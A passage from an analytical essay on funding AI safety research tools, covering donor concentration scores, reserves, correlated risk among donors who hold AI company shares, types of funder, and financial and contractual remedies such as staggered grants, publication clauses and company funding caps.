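| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66 | $480,000 | $40,000 | 7.5 months |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34 | $240,000 | $20,000 | 15 months |

Both projects have three funders, but the second has twice as long to replace one that leaves. Seven and a half months is enough time to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, but not to wait for a new government programme like AI Forge.

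Redwood Research's accounts show how a reserve can help. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million and still had $6.5 million in assets. At that rate of spending, the assets would have lasted about 27 months if Redwood could spend all of them, and Coefficient's large grant arrived well before then. The fall in revenue may look worse than it was, because US charities often record a multi-year grant as income in the year a donor promises it. The essay gets some totals for other organisations wrong, so Redwood's tax filings are a safer guide.

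When a funder collapses, a project may have to return money it has already received. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in 2022, grants from its Future Fund were subject to clawbacks, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. If the 80-10-10 project also had to return $100,000, its runway would shrink from 7.5 months to five. Jeff Kaufman, quoted in the same article, expects gifts from Anthropic employees to be safe from clawbacks even if the AI industry collapses, because the employees earned their shares legitimately.

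### Donors who depend on the same companies

The concentration score treats funders' departures as independent, but donors who hold shares in AI companies may all have to cut their giving at once. Suppose the three donors in the 40-30-30 project all hold these shares. If share prices halve and each donor gives half as much, the project loses $300,000 a year, more than it would lose if its largest donor left, and its reserve lasts 12 months. If all three stop giving, the reserve lasts six months.

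If only the two small donors in the 80-10-10 project hold AI shares and both stop giving, the project loses $120,000 a year and its reserve lasts 30 months. It gets through the crash much more easily, despite having the worse concentration score.

The same problem affects estimates for the whole field. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what the main AI safety donors gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Coefficient's share falls from roughly three-quarters to 56%, and the concentration score falls from about 0.55 to 0.38. These figures are rough because many of the amounts are guesses and some money appears twice. They suggest a healthier mix of donors, but one of the largest newcomers, the OpenAI Foundation, with an expected $250 million, holds most of its wealth as a stake in OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth,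 so the projected growth in AI philanthropy could lower the score further while making donors more likely to cut back together.

A better calculation groups donors by the source of their wealth before squaring the shares. If all three donors in the 40-30-30 project depend on AI companies, they count as one group and the score is 1. The 80-10-10 project has one group of 80% and another of 20%, for a score of 0.68. A maintainer would have to ask donors what they own, and some would refuse to answer.

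The score should also include donated computing. If a company lends the $600,000 project 16 GPUs worth $280,000 a year, the loan makes up about 32% of the project's total resources but isn't in the cash budget. Access to a closed model is harder to include because a project usually can't buy it elsewhere.

### The four kinds of funder compared

| | Philanthropy | Government | AI companies | Member-funded foundations |
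|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the agenda | Donors choose projects, but general support leaves details to the recipient | Agencies set the topics and eligibility rules | Companies choose which methods and tools to release or support | Paying members control the budget, while maintainers usually control the code |
| Usual term | A few months to a year for small tools, longer for large organisations | One to five years | One release, fellowship or credit grant | Yearly fees |
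| Maintenance | Sometimes, often alongside new features | Rarely, apart from programmes like Germany's | Mostly left to recipients | Shared services, with many developers on members' payrolls |
| Computing | Cash to rent it | Shared national machines | Credits, or tools already trained | Little unless members donate it |
| Closed models | None | Mostly for government testers | The only direct source | None unless a member offers it |
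| Main way of failing | The donor loses interest or wealth | Politics changes, or the award ends | The company changes its strategy | Too few members join or stay |

Combining funders helps most when they are likely to withdraw for different reasons. A government grant could pay for GPUs, a philanthropist could pay a maintainer, and a lab could supply new methods. If the lab lost interest, researchers would still have a working service and someone to repair it. But if the maintainer's grant ended, the GPUs would soon be of little use, so a project should secure funding for essential salaries before adding services.

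### Financial remedies

Multi-year core funding lets a maintainer plan beyond the next proposal and spend money on repairs that no donor specifically requested. The donor bears most of the cost. A promise of $200,000 a year for three years commits $600,000, of which $400,000 could go to a tool that researchers stopped using after the first year. A clause that lets the donor leave with 12 months' notice would reduce that possible waste to $200,000 and still give the staff time to find other funding.

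Staggering the end dates of grants prevents a project from losing all its funding at once. If all three grants in the 40-30-30 example expired together and none was renewed, the project's reserve would last six months. If they expired a year apart, the project would at first lose at most 40% of its funding, and the same reserve would cover that gap for 15 months. The easiest way to start is with grants of one, two and three years, each followed by three-year renewals. But the team then has to negotiate a renewal every year, and one donor has to accept a longer first commitment than the others.

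A reserve helps a project when a funder leaves, whatever the reason. A project that saved 10% of its $600,000 annual income would need five years to build up $300,000. Some donors will object to leaving that sum in a bank when it could pay a developer for two years. Projects also usually can't save grants made for a particular task. A donor who wants a project to last should therefore give some money explicitly for its reserve.

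More donors also mean more paperwork. Suppose each application takes 40 hours, each grant requires another 20 hours of reporting, and half of the applications succeed. Raising $600,000 through three grants of $200,000 then takes six applications and 300 hours. Raising it through 12 grants of $50,000 takes 24 applications and 1,200 hours, or two-thirds of a working year. If an employee costs $150,000 a year, the cost of this work rises from $25,000 to $100,000, a sixth of the budget. If only 19% of applications succeeded, as at the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023–24, the 12 grants would take about one and a half people working full-time.

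With 12 equal donors and a $300,000 reserve, losing one would leave the project with six years of runway. Hardly any project needs that much protection, so three or four substantial grants are usually a better use of staff time. Donors can reduce the paperwork by accepting each other's applications and reports. They also need to talk to each other because, as Lewars notes, two grantmakers sometimes pay for the same thing by accident. The more independent donors there are, the more likely it is that one will fund a project the others rejected as harmful.

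*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* presents the safety group's range of donors as a way to maintain its independence. A large donor could help small tool projects seek the same protection. Coefficient says many of its best grantees want less than half their money to come from any one source, and it has sometimes matched other donors' gifts dollar for dollar. Matching works well for a group with a fundraiser, but a lone maintainer would probably do better if Coefficient introduced them to other donors directly.

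### Contractual remedies

A publication clause should specify who can see a result before release, how long they have to respond and what they can ask the researchers to remove. For example, a lab could have 30 days to identify security risks and confidential information, but no right to object to an unfavourable conclusion. The clause should also cover code and trained tools, because other researchers may be unable to test a paper without them. Negotiating it takes lawyers' time, and a company may offer less access, or none, to a group that insists on it. A project that accepts restrictions to keep its access should at least publish them.

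A limit on any one company's share protects a project's agenda as well as its budget. If the limit is a fraction *c* and the project has other income *I*, the most it can accept from the company is

*cI* ÷ (1 − *c*)

If an AI company may provide at most 20% of a project's budget and other funders give $600,000, the company can give up to $150,000. A lab that offered the $255,000 needed to host a demanding new tool would be $105,000 over the limit. The project could turn down the excess or raise another $420,000 elsewhere, but either choice might delay a tool that researchers want. It could sensibly make an exception for a one-time hosting cost, provided the company's money never paid the salaries that the rest of the project depends on. Credits, fellowships and donated staff time should count towards the limit, or a company could easily get around it.

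A plan for handing over data is the cheapest remedy. The project keeps a second copy of its files with another organisation, gives at least two people administrator access, and agrees in writing who would take over the domain. Once a year, someone outside the main team tries to restore the service from the copy, because an untested backup may not work. For Neuronpedia, storage and two weeks of an engineer's time would cost about $7,000 a year. This would preserve the files and the web address but not the live service. The project would need to protect private user data separately or delete it.
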